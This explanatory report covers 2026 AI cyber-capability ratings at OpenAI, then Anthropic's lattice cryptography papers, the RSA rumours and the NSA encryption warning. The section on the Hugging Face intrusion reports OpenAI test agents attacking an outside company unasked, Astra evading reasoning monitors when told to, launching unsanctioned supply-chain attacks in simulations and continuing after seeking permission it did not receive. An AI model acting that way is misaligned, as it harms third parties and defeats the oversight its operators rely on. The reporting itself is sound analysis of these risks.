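
A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

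### High as a precaution

OpenAI first used the High label for cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026). However, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High, and was treating it as High because it could not rule that out.

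The card explains that OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each took three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from beginning to end, and working consistently. OpenAI had a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It was level with its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on hacking puzzles and scored 90% against 87% on the consistency test. The larger gain was in simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

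OpenAI called passing these tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. The simulated networks, for example, lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, with mixed results. The older GPT-5.2-thinking, which OpenAI had not rated High, matched or beat it in all three categories of short challenges, though Irregular ran the older model with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the longer attack scenarios.

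A precautionary label means that the company's tests can no longer show that a model falls below the threshold. Such a label is hard for outsiders to refute, because a model that fails one test might succeed with better tools or more time. If the company instead reported that the model had done what the definition describes, outsiders could challenge that result by repeating the test. A precautionary label can still be sensible, since waiting for proof could mean releasing the model without the safeguards it needs.

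### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI wrote its 7 August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), in a hurry. It had run the tests over "the past few days" and reached its conclusion "last night". It cited internal evaluations and expert assessments but did not name any of the tests. It promised stricter security, paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and said that government agencies would test the model. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

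OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. It summarised the threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This summary is slightly weaker than the formal definition, which requires exploits of all severity levels in critical systems without human intervention.

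The post and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the model's release on 3 September, finally provided evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of them during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different one from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

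The best evidence came from tests on real software, which were closest to the definition. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a widely used browser and could run commands on the computer. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections, a detail OpenAI had left out on 1 September. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours. By comparison, the Firefox exploits Anthropic counted in April worked only with the browser's sandbox removed.

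OpenAI withheld the names of both products, their configurations and the workings of the exploits, because users might still be running vulnerable versions. It said it had reported the flaws to the maintainers, who could check them, but its account of these tests did not include the kind of digital fingerprints that Anthropic published in April. One browser and one operating system are also limited evidence for a claim about "many" systems. In another internal test, Astra broke 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to some in OpenAI's own systems. That was a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke one, but still less than half of the targets.

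It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its rule about halting development. It had paused some training for two weeks after a security incident in July, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before it declared the model Critical, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI said it had first introduced new safety and security requirements. The restart was consistent with the 2025 framework if those requirements amount to a Critical standard, but the company described them only in outline.

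### Irregular's tests of Astra

Irregular also tested Astra, in cooperation with OpenAI. Its main test, FrontierCyber, gives the model goals to achieve on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system that let it run its own commands on the server.

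These results strongly support OpenAI's claim that Astra was a big advance, but they give less support to the Critical label. Both of OpenAI's conditions for Critical involve hardened targets. Neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI itself reported this finding in its system card.

The two companies may both be right. Irregular kept its tests off the public internet, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra access to the web and many hours to work. "Fully hardened" may also be a stricter standard than OpenAI's "hardened". The results on the Elite challenges are limited evidence, because Irregular groups its challenges by predicted difficulty and the predictions seem rough. Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but only 30% of the "Medium" ones. Still, the evidence that Astra can defeat hardened systems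 comes mainly from OpenAI's internal tests, which are also the hardest for outsiders to examine.

Irregular's other results show progress in long attacks but not in avoiding detection. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of ten long attack scenarios, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none in February. Astra scored 52% on avoiding detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol (51%) and GPT-5.3-Codex (53%). The challenges may have changed since February, but the detection score would matter a good deal to people defending a real company's network.

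The system card's assessment of cyber capability cites no result from CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The Critical label describes what Astra can do on request, but OpenAI also had reason to worry about its models acting without being asked. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own AI agents had probably carried it out, and said so publicly the next day. The agents had been undergoing a test of their ability to write exploits. OpenAI later stressed that Astra was not involved.

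This disclosure was much stronger than Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 because the victim confirmed the intrusion before OpenAI explained it. OpenAI also admitted that its own test had harmed another company, which hurts OpenAI even if it also advertises the model's power.

Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the incident on 26 August. It is hard for reviewers to establish why agents acted as they did, because a model's written reasoning may leave out important information. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning when told to do so. The agents in July were not Astra, so this finding is only a reason for caution.

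Fortune's headline called the incident a "rogue AI attack". Sceptics such as the AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf objected, with good reason, to calling the models "rogue". The word obscures OpenAI's role, since the company had told the models to write exploits and had failed to contain them. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, which implies that the test ran without them. But nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so better containment would have solved only part of the problem. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios.

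OpenAI presented Astra as much better behaved. OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to say that not observing failures did not prove reliability in other settings.

On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain, the shared code that other programs are built from, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Simulations cannot show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but Astra behaved worse than its predecessors in this test despite its perfect score on OpenAI's.

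OpenAI already knew about results of this kind at launch. Socket, which sells software security, pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the system card described them but the launch announcement did not. In some of those tests, Astra asked for permission and then continued without getting it.

### Who may use the full model

Unlike Anthropic, which had kept Mythos Preview from the general public, OpenAI released Astra widely but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers would get these abilities first, followed by defenders in an access programme called Daybreak Blue. The policy was much tighter than in February, when any logged-in user could use GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber abilities by default and only frequent users of the riskier functions had to verify their identity.

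OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops. OpenAI admitted that the safeguards would cause more friction at first than it ultimately wanted. It justified this by saying that they had improved, with Astra refusing 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

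Defenders may have to wait for access to a tool that could find flaws in their systems, while attackers can turn to other companies' models. Restricting access also makes OpenAI's claim harder to check. The exploit scores in the September post came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, so a researcher who tests the ordinary version cannot expect to reproduce them.

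## The RSA rumours and the lattice papers, November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for mathematical problems closely related to the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. At the key sizes in use, the algorithm is far slower than existing attacks. In the week before, many people had come to fear something much worse, that an AI laboratory had broken RSA, although no laboratory had claimed to have done so. Anthropic had sent its results to outside cryptographers for review, and meanwhile accurate and inaccurate accounts of AI code-breaking spread together.

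### From private review to public rumour

Anthropic shared the results with several cryptographers on 16 November. The date comes from *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel that includes some of those cryptographers. At about the same time, lattice specialists met at MIT for the "Lattice Frontier" workshop, which included a session titled "Understanding the Anthropic results". Other researchers in the field learned of the finding after the workshop, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

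That autumn, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a mathematician working with Claude had claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. RSA also depends on prime numbers, but some experts cautioned that such results may be no use against it without a fast way to find the two primes behind a key, The Straits Times reported in *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a draft tracker of the rumour, traced it to October speculation about AI's mathematical results, followed by anonymous posts in November.

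The rumour became widely known through Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin. On 24 November he mentioned in the comments on his blog that he had repeatedly heard that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had found an efficient way to factor large numbers. He wrote a full post the next day. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is 'Virtually Certain' OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography 'Bombshells'* quotes the two phrases that were most widely repeated.

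Aaronson was "virtually certain" that at least one of the companies had some major result in cryptography, but much less sure that it was a factoring algorithm. The distinction mattered because an algorithm that factored large numbers quickly on ordinary computers could expose RSA keys without a quantum computer. He had not seen any of the work, and he warned that the story might have changed as people passed it on, according to ASCII.jp's *AIが暗号技術を揺るがす発見？*.

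Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, had heard three rumours, one about factoring, one about elliptic curves and one about Ring-LWE, a lattice problem. Only the Ring-LWE rumour resembled what Anthropic later published.

Real research may also have contributed to the confusion. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) described six AI-generated mathematics papers from Google Research as a likely source of the factoring story. Guillemet pointed out that they concerned the number field sieve, the best published method of factoring large numbers on ordinary computers. Earlier estimates of the method's running time relied on unproved assumptions. The papers removed the need for those assumptions but did not make the method faster. It is unclear whether they started the rumour, since Aaronson's sources were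 talking about OpenAI and Anthropic. Another paper, published on 23 November, used AI to make a quantum attack on RSA more efficient, but that attack still needs a large quantum computer.

*Nature* reported the story on 26 November under the headline "Has AI just cracked Internet encryption? Rumoured 'bombshell' stuns scientists". A similar rumour had circulated in November 2023, when an unverified letter online claimed that an OpenAI system could break AES, but no evidence for the claim ever emerged.

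On 27 November Aaronson narrowed his claim, writing that the breakthrough he had specific information about "will not lead to imminent danger for any currently deployed cryptosystems". This statement gave readers good reason to calm down, though it did not cover the other results he had heard about only as rumours. It received much less attention than his first post.

### The weekend before publication

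On Sunday 29 November Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, posted a link to the new website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The site listed respected cryptographers and promised a statement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, the site cautioned that the cryptographers were preparing to respond to a significant incident. It did not name the algorithm involved. A few hours later an organiser of the MIT workshop renamed "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". People who had noticed the old title took the change as a further sign that somebody was hiding something.

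A rumour spread that weekend that an American laboratory had broken RSA-2048, the common form of RSA. Elon Musk said he had "heard this" from a few people. He gave no evidence, though readers might have assumed he knew more than they did because he runs an AI company. Germany's cyber-security agency, the BSI, began examining the claims.

By Monday the secret was leaking through a hash of the main paper's title. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, had posted the hash so that he could later prove he had known the title. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Michael DeBono used Google's Gemini and Anthropic's own Fable to guess plausible titles until he found the right one. A hash is very hard to reverse, but anyone can hash a guess and see if it matches, and mathematical titles use a small and predictable vocabulary. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long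 random number to the title before hashing it.

The title, which began "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms", showed specialists that the paper was about lattices and quantum computers. NPR then reported some of the details after speaking to three researchers who had reviewed the work. Hours before the release, Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson responded to the rumours by asking the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Anthropic published the papers on Monday night, and CIRG's assessment appeared the same day.

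### What the quantum algorithm solves

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on learning with errors, or LWE, the problem of solving equations whose answers are all slightly off. In the plain version, the numbers in the equations follow no pattern, which leaves an attacker little structure to exploit but makes the keys large. The smallest public key in FrodoKEM, the best-known scheme of this kind, is 9,616 bytes, compared with 800 bytes in ML-KEM.

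The structured versions save space with a rule for turning one list of numbers into many. The rule moves every number one place to the right, brings the last number round to the front, and changes that number's sign, so (3, 1, 0, 2) becomes (−2, 3, 1, 0). Repeating the rule produces further lists, so a scheme can use four related lists while storing only one. Mathematicians describe this as multiplication in a power-of-two cyclotomic ring. "Power-of-two" refers to the length of the list, called the degree and written *n*, which is 4 here and 256 in ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

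When each equation uses single lists of this kind, the problem is called Ring-LWE. The two standards use Module-LWE, in which each equation combines several lists, and the number of lists is the rank, *k*. The smallest version of ML-KEM has rank 2 and the largest has rank 4, so they are named ML-KEM-512 (2 × 256) and ML-KEM-1024 (4 × 256).

Ryan (2026), writing for the security company Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explained that the most practical attacks had essentially ignored this repeating pattern and treated the structured lattice like any other. Anthropic's algorithm uses the pattern. For a fixed rank, CIRG gives the algorithm's running time as *n* raised to a power proportional to the logarithm of *n*.

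That makes it quasi-polynomial, which falls between polynomial and exponential time. The power rises with *n*, but very slowly. The logarithm of 256 to base 2 is 8, and doubling *n* to 512 raises it only to 9. The simplest running time of this type, *n* to the power log *n*, therefore grows from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ steps, whereas an exponential running time of 2ⁿ grows from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

The result surprised even specialists, one of whom told NPR so anonymously before publication. It applies only to what CIRG describes as "some versions" of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, and Ryan notes that the size of the errors and the modulus also make a large difference. The modulus, 3,329 in ML-KEM, is the number by which a scheme divides its results, keeping only the remainders. Ryan adds that the result could affect the security analysis of FN-DSA, the name under which NIST is standardizing Falcon, because that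 scheme uses the same kind of ring.

### Why the attack loses at real key sizes

The number of steps an attack takes can grow slowly with *n* and still be enormous when *n* is small. The table compares two attacks with formulas invented for illustration. The old attack takes 2 to the power *n*/2 steps, and the new one takes 2 to the power 20 × (log *n*)², with logarithms to base 2.

| *n* (toy example) | Old attack | New attack |
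|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2³³⁸⁰ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁵¹²⁰ |

The new attack overtakes the old one at a size somewhere between 4,096 and 8,192, and is far better above that. But neither attack is feasible at those sizes, and at 256 the new one is vastly worse.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA also never move down this table because, as CIRG points out, their stronger versions keep *n* at 256 and raise the rank, *k*, instead. The running time of Anthropic's algorithm rises steeply with rank, because its exponent is multiplied by some polynomial in *k*. If that polynomial were *k*², which is another invented figure, going from ML-KEM-512 to ML-KEM-1024 would double *k* and quadruple the new attack's exponent. The exponent for the older attacks would roughly double, so the new attack would fall even further behind them.

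When Aaronson wrote his post on 30 November, he had only the title and what people had told him, and he did not know about the dependence on rank. He wrote that the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were "not really 'post-quantum' at all", and that the attack was impractical because of bad constants. He corrected his account after reading the paper. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes his update, in which he calls the dependence on rank the most important new information. Aaronson now thought the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone could reduce that dependence.

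CIRG described the scale of the attack on the actual standards as "galactic", a term computer scientists use for algorithms that beat their rivals only on problems too large for anyone ever to encounter. CIRG wrote that attacking even the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations under assumptions that favour the attacker. If every atom in the observable universe had performed a billion operations a second since the Big Bang, the total would be about 2³⁵⁴.

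NPR gave the same figure as a number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. CIRG meant the number of operations, which measures how much work the machine does rather than its size. CIRG gave the figure as an illustration, not a precise estimate, and had used AI models to help optimise the attack and work out how much computation the attack would need. An error in that work could be very large without changing the conclusion.

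Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, reached a similar view in *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026). Its researchers wrote that the attacks need quantum computers that do not exist and would take longer to run than the life of the galaxy.

The reassurance does depend on nobody greatly improving the algorithm. CIRG expects improvements soon, and considers it an open question whether they will reduce the work needed to attack the real standards. In the toy table, just replacing the 20 in the new attack's formula with a 2 would reduce the work at *n* = 256 from 2¹²⁸⁰ to 2¹²⁸, the same as for the old attack. Nobody knows if a comparable improvement to the real algorithm is possible. Anthropic said it had tested whether the method could be extended into a practical threat and that "it could not", but this shows only that one company failed in a limited time.

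### The three papers on unstructured lattices

The other three papers made Anthropic more confident in unstructured lattices, the kind without the repeating pattern. They attracted far less attention. MeriTalk summarised the research as showing how solving one lattice problem can help solve another and as refining estimates of how well existing techniques work.

In the first sort of result, called a reduction, a cryptographer shows that anyone who could solve problem A could use the same method to solve problem B. If experts have failed to solve B for decades, they have reason to expect that A is hard too. Better estimates help more directly, because designers choose key sizes by calculating how much computation the best known attack would need. CIRG thought these findings strengthened the theoretical foundation of cryptography based on unstructured lattices.

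Anthropic also reported finding no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or unstructured, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG called this "meaningful evidence" that unstructured schemes would resist quantum computers. A failed search is stronger evidence when more effort went into it, and outsiders can't judge that effort unless the laboratory reports it. This is presumably why CIRG asked AI laboratories to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they devoted to each.

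AI work separate from Anthropic's had improved attacks for ordinary computers. CIRG mentions recent attacks of this type on structured lattices, with running times slightly better than exponential. They build on what CIRG describes as OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that certain logic puzzles always take exponential time.

Anthropic attributed all four papers to an unreleased research version of Claude. It also published the main claims as proofs in Lean, the language for computer-checked mathematics that it had used for part of its AES result, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. Nobody can test the algorithm by running it, because the quantum computers it needs do not exist. Ryan told the Wall Street Journal that this makes such findings hard to verify, according to The Free Press Journal's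 *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its stated assumptions, but not that the theorem describes ML-KEM as people use it. Readers on 1 December were relying on cryptographers' judgement for that.

### What the reviewers advised

CIRG had 21 members and called its statement an initial assessment. The group was not entirely separate from Anthropic, the company it was assessing. Anthropic had briefed several members in advance, and an Anthropic engineer had publicised the group's website. But the members included leading lattice specialists with their own reputations to protect, and the papers were public, so other cryptographers could quickly expose a misleading assessment.

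The group recommended that organisations continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. A quantum computer needs far fewer resources to break RSA or elliptic curves than to run Anthropic's attack. Anyone who abandoned ML-KEM because of the papers and stayed with RSA would therefore have weaker protection.

CIRG also advised people adopting the current standards to choose the highest security level that each application can support. That is especially good advice against this attack, because the highest levels have the highest ranks. CIRG encouraged hybrids, which combine schemes based on different kinds of mathematics, and systems designed so that their owners can replace one scheme quickly. Hybrids were already common. Aaronson said there was no immediate danger, partly because schemes based on Module-LWE are apparently not used on their own.

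CIRG "strongly" recommended that NIST and similar bodies prioritise standardising more public-key schemes with diverse designs, even if these are somewhat less efficient. This was its most demanding recommendation. Aaronson had argued for years that designers should accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, and he thought the papers justified his fears. He expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices. CIRG wanted alternatives ready but did not tell anyone to abandon ML-KEM, which seems the better response to an attack that is currently useless and may or may not improve.

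There are other obstacles besides the larger keys. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, wrote that researchers "desperately" needed alternatives for systems that compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Signatures are easier to replace because the attack does not affect those based on hash functions. Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher, said the papers vindicated Bitcoin's and Ethereum's plans to rely on hash-based signatures.

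Britain's NCSC agreed that the attack fell far short of compromising the standards. It did not change its guidance or deadlines, including a 2031 deadline for moving high-priority systems, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. The BSI examined the weekend's claims in response to the RSA rumour and was not assessing the lattice papers.

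Ryan told organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because they were more likely to expose data by making a mistake in a hurried change than to lose it to this attack. NIST had not commented by 1 December, and Ryan expected it to take weeks or months to work out what the papers meant for the standards. On 2 December, US agencies urged a faster transition in statements that went well beyond these four papers.

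Anthropic still considered ML-KEM and ML-DSA "two of the strongest public key algorithms available", but the work had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. It called the main result "a limited signal" that someone might find weaknesses in them later.

### The argument over Anthropic's silence

Few cryptographers objected to the research. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT computer scientist and CIRG member who works on lattice cryptography himself, told NPR that people with the best AI models trying to break cryptography "should be encouraged", because people trust it only if it survives such attempts. He also said the result was no reason to panic about banking, because it would matter only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth.

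Critics objected to how Anthropic handled the days before publication. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer, had obtained a draft. On Monday, before the papers were out, he wrote on X that he did not believe the result affected Bitcoin or Ethereum as they are used today. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), he asked the next day why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" about deployed cryptography and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people. Aaronson also could not understand why Anthropic had not released the paper when the rumours began, given that it posed no imminent threat.

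Their case is strong because the usual reason for secrecy did not apply. There was no flaw to patch, and an attacker who read the paper on 16 November could not have used it. Anthropic had kept the HAWK attack private for weeks in July under similar conditions, but very few people outside the field had heard of HAWK. A quantum attack on the mathematics behind worldwide standards was always more likely to leak and to frighten people when it did.

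The best reason to wait was that the result might have been wrong. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that he said solved some versions of plain LWE in polynomial time, which would have been much worse for lattice cryptography than Anthropic's result. Eight days later he acknowledged an error he could not fix. But Anthropic's critics could cite the same episode as a reason not to wait, because other researchers found the error only after Chen had published. More people can check a public paper than a private draft, though everyone affected by the result has to worry while it is being checked.

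One clear benefit of the private review was that an assessment by independent specialists appeared with the papers, so reporters could quote it at once. If Anthropic had published on 16 November, readers would have had only the company's word that an attack on ML-KEM's mathematics was harmless. Working out that the attack needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations takes time, even with AI models to help.

But Anthropic could have kept the papers under review and still said on 26 November that its result did not concern RSA and threatened no system in use. That would have answered much of the fear. Companies have reasons to avoid such statements. Anthropic could not have ruled out a factoring algorithm at OpenAI, and if it denies every false rumour, people will treat its next silence as a confession. Those reasons were fairly good while the story was mostly anonymous posts, but they were much weaker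 by 29 November, when Anthropic's own engineer directed the public to a panel preparing for an unnamed incident. Anthropic had then confirmed that something was coming and left people to imagine what it was.

Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, placed more of the blame on the audience. She wished that everyone had waited for the disclosure, and found it ironic that announcing a body set up to give measured guidance had fuelled the speculation. She thought people had mistaken evidence of coordination for evidence of catastrophe. She is right that journalists and commentators treated a rumour as a finding. But it is a lot to ask people to read a warning from eminent cryptographers as reassurance, and CIRG could have avoided the misunderstanding by launching its website and its assessment together.

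Another AI-assisted paper from the same month shows that one section can be enough to prevent this kind of confusion. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) concerns a problem about quantum states that is closely linked to LWE. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found the main result in July in a conversation with the author. Readers who knew of the link might have thought that LWE had been broken, so the author included a section headed "Cryptographic non-implications". The section explains that the known way of converting LWE into this problem gives too few usable quantum states for the algorithm to work. Anthropic had a harder task because its result did apply to some versions of the problems behind the standards, which took longer to explain. It gave that explanation on 30 November, when the RSA story had already been circulating for days.

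Speculation about RSA continued after publication. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* argued that a public break would already have caused unmistakable disruption. That is true, but a laboratory that found a method and kept it secret would cause none. On 30 November Aaronson wrote that he had no specific information about any imminent danger to current encryption, only many rumours that he could neither trace nor entirely dismiss. The lattice papers probably accounted for one of the three rumours Guillemet had heard. There was still no public evidence for the rumours about factoring and elliptic curves.

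## The NSA warning about undisclosed discoveries, December 2026

On 2 December 2026, two days after Anthropic published its lattice papers, the US government revealed that AI companies had privately told it about discoveries affecting encryption that people actually use. It issued two statements, one much more alarming than the other. Neither identified the discoveries, the companies or the affected systems. As of 4 December the details were still secret, and outsiders were trying to infer them from the government's advice.

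### Two statements on the same day

In its own release, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the text, which attributes the discoveries to "frontier SI companies". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", according to Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026). The NSA wrote that the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, presented "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

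The NSA issued the other statement jointly with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The three agencies confirmed the disclosures but judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. They reached this view "in consultation with these technology companies", so the reassurance depends partly on the judgement of the companies that made the discoveries.

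The two statements are compatible, because the agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread. An attack that is very expensive for each key could endanger an embassy now and never be worth using on an ordinary person. The NSA was also writing to people whose secrets stay sensitive for decades, so traffic that an adversary records now could still matter when the attack becomes affordable. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies also expect criminals and foreign adversaries to get similar AI capabilities. That is a reason to hurry even if nobody can use the attack yet.

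Part of the NSA's warning repeated *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), in which the NSA and two other agencies warned about attackers who collect encrypted data now to read later. The new part was the disclosures from AI companies. The NSA combined these with quantum computing in one "significant threat", so readers could not tell how much each contributed.

Several outlets connected the warning to Anthropic's lattice papers. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, noted that the NSA had not said whether the disclosures went beyond published work. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, also found the connection unclear, since the NSA had referred to "companies" in the plural and left its lattice standards unchanged. The papers would be a strange reason for the warning, because they cast long-term doubt on the algorithms the NSA wanted people to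 adopt.

British officials partly settled this on 3 December, three days after the lattice papers became public. They confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in current use but said there was "no immediate threat", according to a report in The Register that Tsai quotes. This confirmation may not be independent, because the NCSC's parent agency, GCHQ, works closely with the NSA and could have relied on the same briefing. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up their plans but recommended "a measured approach" for most users, as Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

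### What the companies added

Late on 2 December, a group of technology companies published a two-sentence joint statement. They "strongly" supported the government's guidance and promised to help organisations follow it. Tsai quotes a MacRumors report that lists eight signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Cybernews' *No longer a drill* adds SpaceX, while Infosecurity Magazine names seven and omits Apple.

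The companies' support is useful in practice because they run many of the browsers, phones and cloud services that would have to change. But they did not say which of them had found something and which had only heard about it.

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said more. He wrote on X that "we were briefed on something", that it was "a big deal", and that he could not yet give all the details. When someone asked which systems were affected, he replied that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves, according to Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí*. The headline of Constantin's *Prince* (2026), in The Next Web, mentioned RSA but not elliptic curves. In a later post, Prince added that "we're not doomed" and that there was still time before any technique became public.

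His posts are first-hand evidence that a briefing took place, and they suggest that it was not about the lattice papers. The day before, Cloudflare had called that research "purely theoretical", according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

His answer about RSA is harder to interpret. He may have meant that the discovery weakens both families of public-key cryptography, or that organisations should plan to replace both, which was already standard advice because of quantum computers. He gave no evidence for the stronger reading.

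Cloudflare also moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027, according to The Post Millennial's *NSA warns US to switch to PQC encryption NOW*. The change commits the company to a lot of work, so it is better evidence of real concern than a post on X, but it adds no details about the attack.

### Valsorda's reading of the NSA guidance

The NSA published a technical advisory for operators along with its release. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, published the same day, cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

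The number is the approximate length, in binary digits, of the numbers the curve uses. Many website certificates use one such curve, P-256, and another, Curve25519, protects web connections and messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. The best established attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than anyone can carry out. The same method takes about 2¹⁹² steps on P-384, a larger curve.

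Valsorda relied mainly on a list of examples from the NSA, which told operators to record which algorithms they use and to look particularly for any missing from its two approved suites. The list included every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, and a type of signature that normally uses Curve25519, but not RSA. For systems that cannot yet move to post-quantum signatures, the NSA recommended P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA as the minimum for new root keys, on which all other certificates depend. It accepted 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems.

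He also argued that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and the agencies had mentioned none. Finally, he noticed that the NSA, which had previously discouraged hybrids, now allowed a hybrid of Curve25519 and ML-KEM. He took this as a sign of haste, because that hybrid is the most widely available post-quantum option.

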